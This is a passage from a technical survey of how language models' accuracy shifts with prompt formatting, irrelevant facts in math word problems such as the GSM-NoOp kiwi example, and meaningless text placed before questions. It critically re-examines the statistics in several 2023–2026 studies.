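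The scoring argument applies less clearly to FormatSpread, for which Sclar and colleagues used two scoring methods. Their main method chooses the most probable valid option, so an unexpected phrasing can't make an answer unreadable, but it has the weakness that Hua and colleagues describe. The other method checks whether the model's reply begins with the correct answer, and it produced larger median spreads, between 12 and 28 points depending on the model. In the stereotype task, the two methods ranked the two formats shown above in opposite orders. The format without colons led by 78 points under the main method, but under the other it scored 33.2% and the format with colons scored 61.2%. Neither gap therefore measures how well the model understands the format.

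### Unreadable answers and wrong answers

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measures how often a program can read a model's answer separately from how often the answer is right. The study gave four models 200 questions from each of seven tasks, each question five times, in five "wrappers" (sets of formatting instructions around the question). The plain wrapper requires the answer alone, another requires JSON, a strict format that programs can read, and a third requires some reasoning followed by the answer. The other two require labelled fields, one with markers around them and one without.

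If $A_f$ is a model's accuracy on a task with wrapper $f$, and $P_f$ is the share of its answers that the scoring program can read, then

$$\text{FSI}=\max_f A_f-\min_f A_f,\qquad \text{PSI}=\max_f P_f-\min_f P_f.$$

FSI stands for Format Sensitivity Index and PSI for Parseability Sensitivity Index. These are the averages over the seven tasks, in percentage points:

| | FSI (accuracy) | PSI (readability) |
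|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The JSON wrapper included an instruction not to use Markdown, but Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with the marks that Markdown puts around computer code. The program could read only 2.8% of its answers, and only 0.7% of all its answers counted as correct. A person could often have read the answers inside the code marks. The low score reveals little about Phi-4's knowledge, but the formatting would be a real failure for a company whose software expects plain JSON.

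Mehta also reports that, after allowing for differences between models, tasks and wrappers, a 10-point drop in readability was associated with a drop of about 8 points in accuracy. Part of this relationship is true by definition, because every unreadable answer counts as wrong. If $R_f$ is the share of readable answers that are correct, then $A_f=P_fR_f$. Reporting $R_f$ would help show whether a wrapper also made the readable answers worse, but for Phi-4 with JSON it would be based on only the 2.8% of answers that were readable, and these may be unusual.

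Some answers were probably unreadable because Mehta limited every reply to 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that follows an instruction to reason first can easily run out of tokens before it reaches the answer. Mehta also evened out the length of the prompts by adding spaces. The average FSI was almost the same for all prompts (39.1 points) as for those of closely matched length (39.4).

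Nearly all of Qwen-2.5-72B's replies were readable, so its result is the most informative about wrong answers. Its accuracy varied by only 2.4 points between the best and worst wrapper. Some of that difference may be chance, because across the study a model given the same prompt five times gave more than one answer in 42% of cases.

### What better scoring leaves unexplained

Hua and colleagues had people check the model's answers to 50 questions from each of the six sets, with all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right with every template or wrong with every template. For the other 27%, about 80 of the 300, whether the answer was correct depended on the template. Rigid scoring can't explain these changes, because people had read the answers.

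| | Model | Same correctness with all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2-9B | 52% |

The 27% is not a flip rate, since a question counts as changed even if only one of the 12 templates differs from the rest. A flip rate for two randomly chosen templates can be worked out from the study's agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa. This is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With an overall accuracy of $p$, the expected flip rate is

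$$(1-\kappa)\times 2p(1-p).$$

The last part can't exceed one half, so the combined kappa of 0.813 implies a flip rate of at most 9.3%. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, where kappa was 0.765, the flip rate was about 4% if the model got 90% of the sampled questions right, as it did on the full set. Answers that change from wrong to right nearly offset those that change from right to wrong, so two templates would typically differ in accuracy there by less than one point.

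Some of the remaining change comes from causes other than the format. In MATH, the templates also had different worked examples. In NarrativeQA, some templates described the story as a thriller or a tale from a magical land, which is more than a change of layout. Marking errors can also look like changes in the answers. If the students' majority verdict were wrong 1% of the time at random, about 11% of perfectly stable questions would appear to change at least once in 12 tries. Models run through a company's servers can also give different answers to the same prompt. Sending one template 12 times and marking the replies in the same way would have measured how much change appears even when the prompt stays the same.

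Answers to the hardest questions seem to be the least stable. On GPQA Diamond, the answers to nearly half the questions changed at least once. This fits the earlier finding that small disturbances change an answer more easily when the model only slightly prefers it.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) helps to explain why the changes cancel out in the average. In a study of four models, 54% of the variability in results on individual questions came from the pairing of template and question. A single template was rarely the best or worst across all questions, so choosing the template with the highest average can't remove most of the variation.

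Sadrieh also examined why training on many phrasings doesn't fully solve the problem. For 57% of the trained parameters, at least two phrasings of the same instruction produced updates in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these updates, and the averaging cancelled about a fifth of their total size. Two methods that resolve the conflicts before averaging nearly halved the variation on individual questions in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy.

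### Larger and newer models

Studies disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to format. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger models were less sensitive, as were models trained to follow instructions. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. The researchers estimated how much each combination of words in a question contributes to the model's score for the correct answer, then measured how those contributions changed between two templates. They didn't measure accuracy or whether the models' answers changed.

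By that measure, models can be unstable even when their answers stay the same. In such cases, most of the important contributions still reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half. This may point to a weakness that would affect answers to another prompt, but it does not harm a user who gets the same correct answer both times.

Accuracy results give weaker evidence that larger models are less sensitive to format. LLaMA-2-70B still had large spreads in the FormatSpread study. From Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B, the accuracy spread across separators fell from 18.3 to 16.1 points on MMLU but rose from 29.1 to 40 points on the common-sense questions. Qwen-2.5-72B was the largest and by far the steadiest of the four models in Mehta's study, but those models differed in more than size.

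None of these studies reports results for the leading commercial models of 2026. The newest commercial models they name, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, date from the first half of 2025. When a judge graded the answers, the standard deviation of GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was about half a point, but its average accuracy was 96%, which left little room for variation. The closest evidence on later models is Basu and Chakraborty's noise floor of about 5%, but their control pairs mixed synonyms with punctuation changes, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of format. A clearer test would give current models hard questions in many formats, repeat each prompt to measure the noise floor, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

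## Irrelevant facts in mathematical word problems

An irrelevant fact in a word problem is harder to dismiss than a colon or a hash sign, because a reader has to understand the problem to know that the fact doesn't matter. Researchers call such a fact a distractor. Much of the research on distractors adds them to problems from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

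*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, GSM-IC, made by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence is that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. With a prompt that demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% to 72.4%.

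Distraction probably did not cause all of that fall in accuracy. The researchers chose the 100 problems because at least one of their prompting methods could solve them, and the same prompt scored only 60.3% on a broader set of GSM8K problems. Some of the original successes were therefore probably fragile, and almost any change to the prompt might have turned them into errors. Comparing different distractors avoids this difficulty. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size, so the content of the sentence mattered.

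With this prompt, the model solved only 6 of the 100 problems regardless of which distractor the researchers added. With the best of the basic prompting methods, it solved 18. This worst-case measure is very strict. Each problem had about 40 versions, so a model that got 98% of versions right, with its errors falling at random, would solve only about 45% of the problems in every version. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised average accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

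### New names and numbers

In the Apple study *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran two tests that are easy to confuse. One replaces the names and numbers in a problem, and the other adds an irrelevant clause. The strength of the evidence differs greatly between them.

For the replacement test, the researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems, and tested 25 models on them. Changing a name is an irrelevant perturbation. Changing a number changes the answer but not the steps that lead to it, so a model that can apply the method should do about as well as on the original questions.

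Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions of the questions than on the originals. Gemma2-9b-it, a small model from Google, got 87.0% of the original questions right and 79.1% of the new versions. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the upper end of the scores on the 50 new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also conclude, much more broadly, that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

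### Whether the scores really fell

The 5,000 new problems are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence, because they come from only 100 questions. A model that doesn't understand discounts may fail all 50 versions of a question about a discount. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the replacement test on 20 open models and allowed for this with a mixed model, a statistical method that gives each question its own level of difficulty. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance that a language model gets version $j$ of question $i$ right, then

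$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1V_{ij}+u_i.$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is 0 for the original question and 1 for a new version, and $\beta_0$ sets the general level of success. The random effect $u_i$ measures how much easier or harder question $i$ is than average for the language model being tested. With this difference accounted for, $\beta_1$ measures the effect of using a new version of the same question.

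The quantity $e^{\beta_1}$ is an odds ratio. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, it was 0.33. If the model had an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, its odds were 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.33 gives 1.32 to 1, or a 57% chance on a new version of the question. On an easy question with a 99% chance, the same odds ratio lowers the chance only to 97%. The model's overall accuracy fell from 87.0% to 79.4%, a much smaller drop than in the first example.

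To see how uncertain each estimate was, the researchers drew 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the statistical model. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. The p-value below is roughly the chance of a difference this large if the language model really did equally well on both sets. The last column gives the change Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported.

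| | Original questions | New versions | Change | p-value | Change in the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | −20.3 points | below 0.001 | −11.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | −7.6 | 0.013 | −5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | −7.6 | 0.026 | +13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.0% | 69.9% | −7.1 | 0.078 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-7b | 48.0% | 47.7% | −0.3 | 0.954 | −24.4 |

Only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. One in 20 such tests should pass by chance even when there is no real change, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's change was still significant. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the claim about reasoning may have been premature.

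The two studies disagree widely about some models. Długosz and colleagues suggest that different versions of the models or small differences in the prompts could be responsible. A copying error may also have contributed, because the 2024 study lists the same score on the new versions of the questions for Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained counterpart (25.6%), although their scores on the originals differ by 17 points. The two Llama-3-8B models also have identical scores on the new versions (74.6%).

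In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, with an average loss of 5.3 points across all 20. Each test depends on 100 original questions that each model answered once, so it could easily miss a loss of that size, and the re-analysis doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. The 19 losses aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same questions, but a small general loss still seems more likely than none.

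### Larger numbers

Even a real loss need not be a failure of reasoning, because the new versions contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in a question by

$$\gamma=\sum_{n}\log_{10}n,$$

where $n$ runs over the whole numbers written as digits. A question containing 44 and 58 has a $\gamma$ of about 3.4, and one containing 440 and 580 has a $\gamma$ of about 5.4, because each extra digit adds 1.

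Adding $\gamma$, the term for number size, to the statistical model removed the significant difference for four of the eight models that had shown one. Larger numbers may therefore explain half of the significant differences, but the evidence is not conclusive. A new term can also remove significance by making the estimate less certain, and for one of the four models the effect of number size was not itself significant.

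Phi-2 provides more direct evidence. Its 20-point loss became a 3.6-point gain when the researchers prompted it to write a short program for each problem, which left the arithmetic to the computer. This prompt also changed the format, but the result is what one would expect if Phi-2 was using the right method and making mistakes in the calculations.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this possibility and thought arithmetic unlikely to matter much. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct for GSM8K and 98.3% for the new versions. But errors accumulate over a solution. If a solution has four equations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, 95.7% of GSM8K solutions and 93.4% of solutions to the new versions would be free of arithmetic errors. This 2.3-point difference is a large part of the 3.4 points that the model lost in the rerun.

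### The original authors' reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues have replied to an earlier critique, by Ivanova and colleagues in 2025, which also found that several of the differences were not statistically significant. They accept that this is so under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who has truly understood a question should get it right every time, whatever the names in it. If $o$ is the original question and $x$ is the same question with new names, a true reasoner should satisfy

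$$P(x\text{ right}\mid o\text{ right})=1,\qquad P(x\text{ right}\mid o\text{ wrong})=0.$$

Gemma2-9b did not meet this standard, and they report that other models behaved similarly.

The critics ask whether average accuracy changed, while the reply is about how often individual answers flip, so both can be right. But the reply's standard is too strict to decide whether a model reasons. A student who makes one careless mistake and then solves the same problem with different names would fail it. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people make such mistakes, though they expect them to be very rare on simple problems. They don't compare the flips with a noise floor, such as the flips caused by an extra space, so the flips may reflect a general sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

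Długosz and colleagues explicitly leave the test with an irrelevant clause out of their re-analysis. The effects in that test are also much larger.

### The five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues call their other test GSM-NoOp, because the added clause calls for no operation. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The size of the fruit doesn't affect how many he has, so the answer is

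$$44+58+2\times44=190.$$

Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 44 + 58 + 83 = 185.

The largest reported drop was for Phi-3-mini, from 83.7% on ordinary GSM8K problems to 18.0%, or 65.7 points. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, but it fell by 17.5 points, from 94.9% to 77.4%. These drops include the effect of new names and numbers, because the researchers added the irrelevant clauses to templates that change both. A fairer baseline is the same templates without the clause. The researchers also made a version with an extra clause that does affect the answer, such as a further change in the price of a phone call, which helps separate the effect of distraction from that of added length.

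| | New names and numbers only | With a relevant clause added | With an irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 63.4% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1% | 68.1% | 22.3% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 80.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 77.4% |

For all six models, the irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more than the relevant one, even though the relevant one makes the problem harder, so added length can't explain most of the loss. The objection about repeated versions doesn't explain it either. If each of the 100 questions counted only once, o1-preview's 15-point loss, the smallest in the table, would still be about three times its standard error of about 5 points.

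The mistakes fit a shortcut of using every number in the problem. This works on ordinary school problems because they rarely contain unneeded numbers. In the standard GSM8K prompt, which Mirzadeh and colleagues used, all eight worked examples also use every number they contain, so the prompt itself could reinforce the shortcut.

Changing the worked examples did not reliably help. The researchers replaced them with eight solved versions of the same question, all without the irrelevant clause, so a model only had to copy the steps with new numbers. Some weaker models improved a great deal, but others, including Llama-3-8B, did not. Examples from other questions that did contain irrelevant clauses left Llama-3-8B's accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered Phi-3's. In GSM-IC, by contrast, one example with a distractor raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%.

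These results show that the models often failed to work out which facts mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues also take them as evidence that the models match patterns without understanding the mathematics. That conclusion is less secure, because irrelevant information also distracts people. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which such information lowered the accuracy of children and even some adults. These errors don't show that the adults can't reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues give no human scores on GSM-NoOp for comparison.

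### Clauses with more than one reading

Human scores would also help address the objection that some of the added clauses are ambiguous. The clause in the kiwi problem is not ambiguous, but those in two of the paper's other examples are more doubtful.

In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19, which comes to $291. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The model o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This is a mistake, since the given prices are current, but the word "assuming" suggests that the information should be used.

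The other example is harder to judge. Someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60, because giving food away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. "If" normally introduces a condition that matters, so a careful reader might also think the question was only about the food that was kept.

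Ambiguity could explain a good part of o1-preview's result but not the results of the weaker models. o1-preview gave the expected answer to 77.4% of the problems, so most of them evidently could be solved as intended, yet Phi-3-mini gave the expected answer to only 18.0%. The researchers also reviewed by hand any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, which should have caught the most ambiguous ones. A blind check like the one suggested for medical cases could settle whether ambiguity explains the errors, and researchers could then drop any clause that often changed people's answers.

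### Distractors generated by a program

A program can avoid this ambiguity by building a problem from a diagram of which quantities depend on which. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built GSM-DC this way in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* The program first chooses a chain of quantities that leads to the answer. For example, a campus has three supermarkets of one brand, a science park has one more market than that, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the park has markets. The program then adds as many as 15 quantities outside the chain, writes everything as sentences and shuffles them. The added quantities can't affect the answer, but the problems read less naturally than those in GSM8K.

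The researchers tested six models on problems that take two to five steps. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of its solutions with one distractor, but only 19% with fifteen. For GPT-4.1, the share fell from 26% to 2%.

A solution fails this test if it contains a single faulty equation or uses a quantity it hasn't yet defined, so GPT-4.1's 98% failure rate doesn't mean that 98% of its final answers were wrong, and their accuracy in fact remained relatively high. All the arithmetic is modulo 5, meaning only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so 4 × 4 equals 1. GPT-4.1's low score with just one distractor suggests that the unusual format was already causing difficulty.

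Yang and colleagues also report that error grows as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems. With that exponent, going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error by $15^{0.49}$, or about 3.8. In the step figures, the error rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of only 1.4, so the exponent doesn't describe them. The general finding that more distractors lead to more error doesn't depend on the exponent.

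Further training on problems with many distractors made models more robust, including on types of problems that the training had not covered. This is some evidence against Mirzadeh and colleagues' view that fine-tuning is unlikely to overcome the weakness. But the training and test problems came from the same generator, so the result may show only that models can learn to handle distractors like those in GSM-DC.

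### Models that reason at length

Newer reasoning models write out long solutions, often checking and revising their work before they answer. This gives them more chances to notice that a fact is irrelevant, but also more chances for it to mislead them. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used GPT-5.4-mini to add irrelevant information to problems from five sets, ranging from GSM-Symbolic to AIME, a difficult American school competition. The table gives the results for the largest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column shows its accuracy after the researchers edited some of its weights.

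| | Original problems | With a distractor | With a distractor, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 87.5% | 80.1% | 84.8% |
| Math500 | 85.8% | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| AMC (American competition) | 77.2% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Gaokao (Chinese university entrance) | 71.9% | 62.3% | 74.3% |
| AIME | 54.4% | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Average | 75.4% | 66.4% | 75.7% |

The average fell by 9 points. The 7-point loss on GSM-Symbolic is much smaller than the losses in the 2024 study, but the added sentences may not be equally misleading, so the comparison isn't a reliable measure of progress. The largest loss, on AIME, amounts to only about 11 of 90 problems.

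GPT-5.4-mini seems to have rarely changed the correct answer by accident, an error that would have lowered the models' scores unfairly. The edited model solved 78.1% of the original problems and 75.7% of those with distractors, and the gap would have been wider if many answers had changed.

Long solutions caused much of the loss in accuracy. Averaged over all five models, accuracy fell from 65.2% on the original problems to 53.7% with distractors. Fu and colleagues also tried budget forcing, an existing method that controls how long a model reasons. It raised accuracy with distractors to 62.4%, recovering 8.7 of the 11.5 points lost, and left accuracy on the original problems almost unchanged at 65.3%.

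This suggests that these models often fail differently from the models that subtracted the small kiwis. An irrelevant fact can start a long series of doubts and revisions, and the model then abandons a sound solution or reaches the 16,384-token limit before finishing. Fu and colleagues emphasise that their method did better still, at 65.5%, so length isn't the whole explanation.

Like the studies of prompt format, these studies leave out the leading commercial models of 2026. The newest commercial models they test for distraction are Grok-3-Beta and GPT-4.1, both from the first half of 2025. The losses among open reasoning models show that long reasoning alone doesn't remove the problem, but not how much of it remains in far more capable systems.

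### Locating the reliance inside a model

The edits come from SWEET, a method that compares a model's internal activity on the same problem with and without a distractor. For each model, Fu and colleagues used 20 problems that it solved in the original version but not with the distractor. At every step, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and the average difference between the two versions gives a direction in which the distractor pushes that list. The researchers estimated one direction from the points in a solution where the distractor most changed the model's prediction of the next word, and another from whole solutions. They then looked at the model's small components, its attention heads (which bring in information from earlier words) and its neurons. If a component adds the vector $c$ to the list, and $d$ is the direction with length 1, the component's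 contribution to the distraction is $d^{\top}c$. SWEET changes the component's output weights so that it adds

$$c'=c-(d^{\top}c)\,d.$$

For example, if $d=(1,0)$ and a component adds $(3,4)$, its contribution is 3, and after the edit it adds $(0,4)$.

The direction estimated from particular points in a solution seems to reflect the use of irrelevant facts. In several models, it was associated with words such as "additionally", "given" and "unrelated". Editing neurons along this direction reduced the share of solutions that repeated the distractor's wording by 77.5%. Editing attention heads along the direction estimated from whole solutions reduced that share by only 0.6%, but made solutions shorter even when there was no distractor. Fu and colleagues link this second direction to overthinking, but only as a hypothesis, because the words associated with the direction made little sense.

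These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the components and saw behaviour change. But they didn't find a small part of the model that handles irrelevant facts. SWEET edits a quarter of the neurons that push in the first direction and every attention head that pushes in the second. In Qwen3-4B, one of the five models, that was 824 heads, about 70% of the total.

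## Meaningless text placed before a question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of invented words, such as "nwz grfogdm qzdk", in front of exam questions. A hurried reader might subtract the five small kiwis because the clause about them belongs to the problem and contains a number, but nobody would mistake these words for relevant information. Most models' overall accuracy barely changed, but on some questions a model's chance of answering correctly rose or fell sharply.

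Language models often receive a question along with a lot of irrelevant text, such as log files, web pages or earlier parts of a conversation. Real text of this kind could happen to contain a useful fact. Using invented words instead rules this out, so any effect they have must come from something other than information about the question.

### The design and the two measures

The researchers generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, leaving out any that were ordinary English words. From these they made ten contexts, each 10,000 tokens (about 21,000 characters) long. They took 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult specialist questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA Diamond.

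Models choose their words partly at random, so each model answered every question 20 times without a context. It then answered twice with each of the ten contexts, which makes another 20 answers. Let $s_{i0}$ be the model's chance of getting question $i$ right without a context, and $s_{ij}$ its chance with context $j$. With $M$ contexts, the change for that question is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0}.$$

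The average of $\Delta_i$ over all $N$ questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. Instability is the average size of the change, regardless of direction:

$$\text{instability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss in the worst tenth of the questions. If $\Delta_{(1)}\le\Delta_{(2)}\le\dots$ are the changes in order, starting with the largest loss, and $m$ is a tenth of $N$, rounded up, then

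$$\text{worst-tail degradation}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)}.$$

Here are ten invented questions.

| Question | Right without context | Right with context | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40% | −60 |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | −20 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | +5 |
| 6 | 80% | 75% | −5 |
| 7 | 60% | 75% | +15 |
| 8 | 30% | 85% | +55 |
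| 9 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 5% | 15% | +10 |

Accuracy is 66% both times, so its change is zero, as it was for model A in the earlier 100-question example. The sizes of the changes add up to 170 points, so the instability is 17 points. The worst tenth is question 1 alone, so worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

Instability differs from a flip rate, which compares single answers. If a model is right half the time with or without a context, an answer given with the context and one given without it will differ in correctness half the time, but the model's instability is zero. Averaging over the contexts first can also hide an effect. If five contexts always led that model to the right answer and the other five always led it to a wrong one, its instability would still be zero.

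### Estimating the noise floor

When each question is answered 20 times with the context and 20 times without it, the measured change is seldom exactly zero, even if the context has no effect. If a model's true chance of being right is 50% in both cases, the two measured accuracies will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. These differences tend to cancel in an ordinary accuracy change but cannot cancel in the instability measure, and worst-tail degradation selects the questions where chance lowered the measured accuracy most.

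Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor from the answers given without a context. Suppose that a model got a question right 14 times out of 20. A program draws 20 results at random from those 20, putting each one back before the next draw, to form a simulated baseline. It draws ten simulated contexts of two results each in the same way. All the simulated results come from the same 20 answers, so any difference between the baseline and the contexts is due to chance. The program does this for every question, calculates the two measures, and repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times. The researchers then subtract the average of each simulated measure from its measured value.

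On GPQA, GPT-5.5 had a measured worst-tail degradation of 28.9 points and a noise floor of 16.8, so more than half of the apparent loss was noise. Subtracting the floor leaves 12.2 points (the figures are rounded). For Mistral Large 3, the measured degradation was 65.3 points and the floor was 12.1, which leaves 53.2.

In a second method, which avoids the subtraction, the researchers used half of the answers to choose the worst tenth of the questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, so bad luck in the first half didn't carry over into the measurement. This gave higher figures than the subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, it gave a loss of 15.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.9 to 24.4. The interval is wide partly because the worst tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions.

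The subtraction probably removes too much, because when a context really harms some questions, those questions make up much of the worst tenth, and chance contributes less than in the simulation.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

These are the GPQA results after the noise correction. The models ran without reasoning, except for the last two. Their reasoning can't be turned off, so they ran at the lowest setting.

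| | Accuracy without context | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
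| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, yet on GPQA it lost an average of 12.2 points on its worst tenth of questions. Some other models' overall accuracy changed more, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 points on GPQA and DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 on SimpleQA. These larger changes are visible from accuracy alone, without the new measures.

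The row for gpt-oss-120b is another sign of overcorrection. Its corrected instability is 1.2 points, which is less than the 2.1-point fall in its accuracy, but the average size of a set of changes can't be smaller than the size of their average.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions account for 88.3% of the total change. Chance alone would produce a similar concentration, because models get most questions either right every time or wrong every time, and random variation affects only the rest. GPT-5.5's noise floors on MMLU-Pro are 2.2 points for instability and 10.6 for worst-tail degradation, so in the simulation the worst tenth contributes about 1.06 of the 2.2 points, or 48%. The best tenth should contribute about as much.

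This mixture of gains and losses helps reconcile earlier findings. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text or blank space between a problem's description and its question. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, while a Gemini model of the same period gained 6.2. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that long sequences of meaningless tokens improve performance, particularly on reasoning tasks. Both results are possible if such text helps with some questions and harms others, and the balance varies by model and task.

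### Which questions change

The affected questions hardly overlapped between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Two models' lists of their 50 most degraded questions had about eight in common, compared with five expected by chance. Noise can make a real correlation look weaker, but the researchers calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22. Knowing which questions are risky for one model is therefore of little use for another.

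Ambiguous wording didn't explain the changes either. Three models judged whether each question was ambiguous or left out necessary information, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the size or direction of the change.

A model's uncertainty was a better predictor of the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty by $s_{i0}(1-s_{i0})$, which is highest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. Its correlation with the squared change was 0.66, but both quantities were calculated from the same baseline answers, so chance variation in those answers inflated the correlation. With separate baseline answers for each quantity, the correlation was 0.21, about half the highest value possible with such noisy data. Uncertainty didn't predict whether the context would help or harm. The link between uncertainty and the size of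 a change matches the earlier finding from compressed models.

In one example from the paper, the question is 22 / 2 + 9. GPT-5.4 began its reply with the wrong option, 19, with and without the meaningless context. Without the context, it then worked through the sum, reached 20 and corrected itself, but with the context it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Another model classified a sample of the new mistakes on MMLU-Pro, and 62% were calculation errors of this kind. The prompt asked for an answer "along with a brief explanation", so a model without a reasoning stage often had to give an answer before doing any calculation.

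### Other kinds of text and other lengths

Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random tokens from its ordinary vocabulary, random web pages, and conversations in which it had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All of them caused instability. The earlier questions caused the most, which the researchers suggest is because they most resemble the task. The different kinds of text affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. So some of the instability seems to come from weaknesses in GPT-5.4 itself that many kinds of text can expose.

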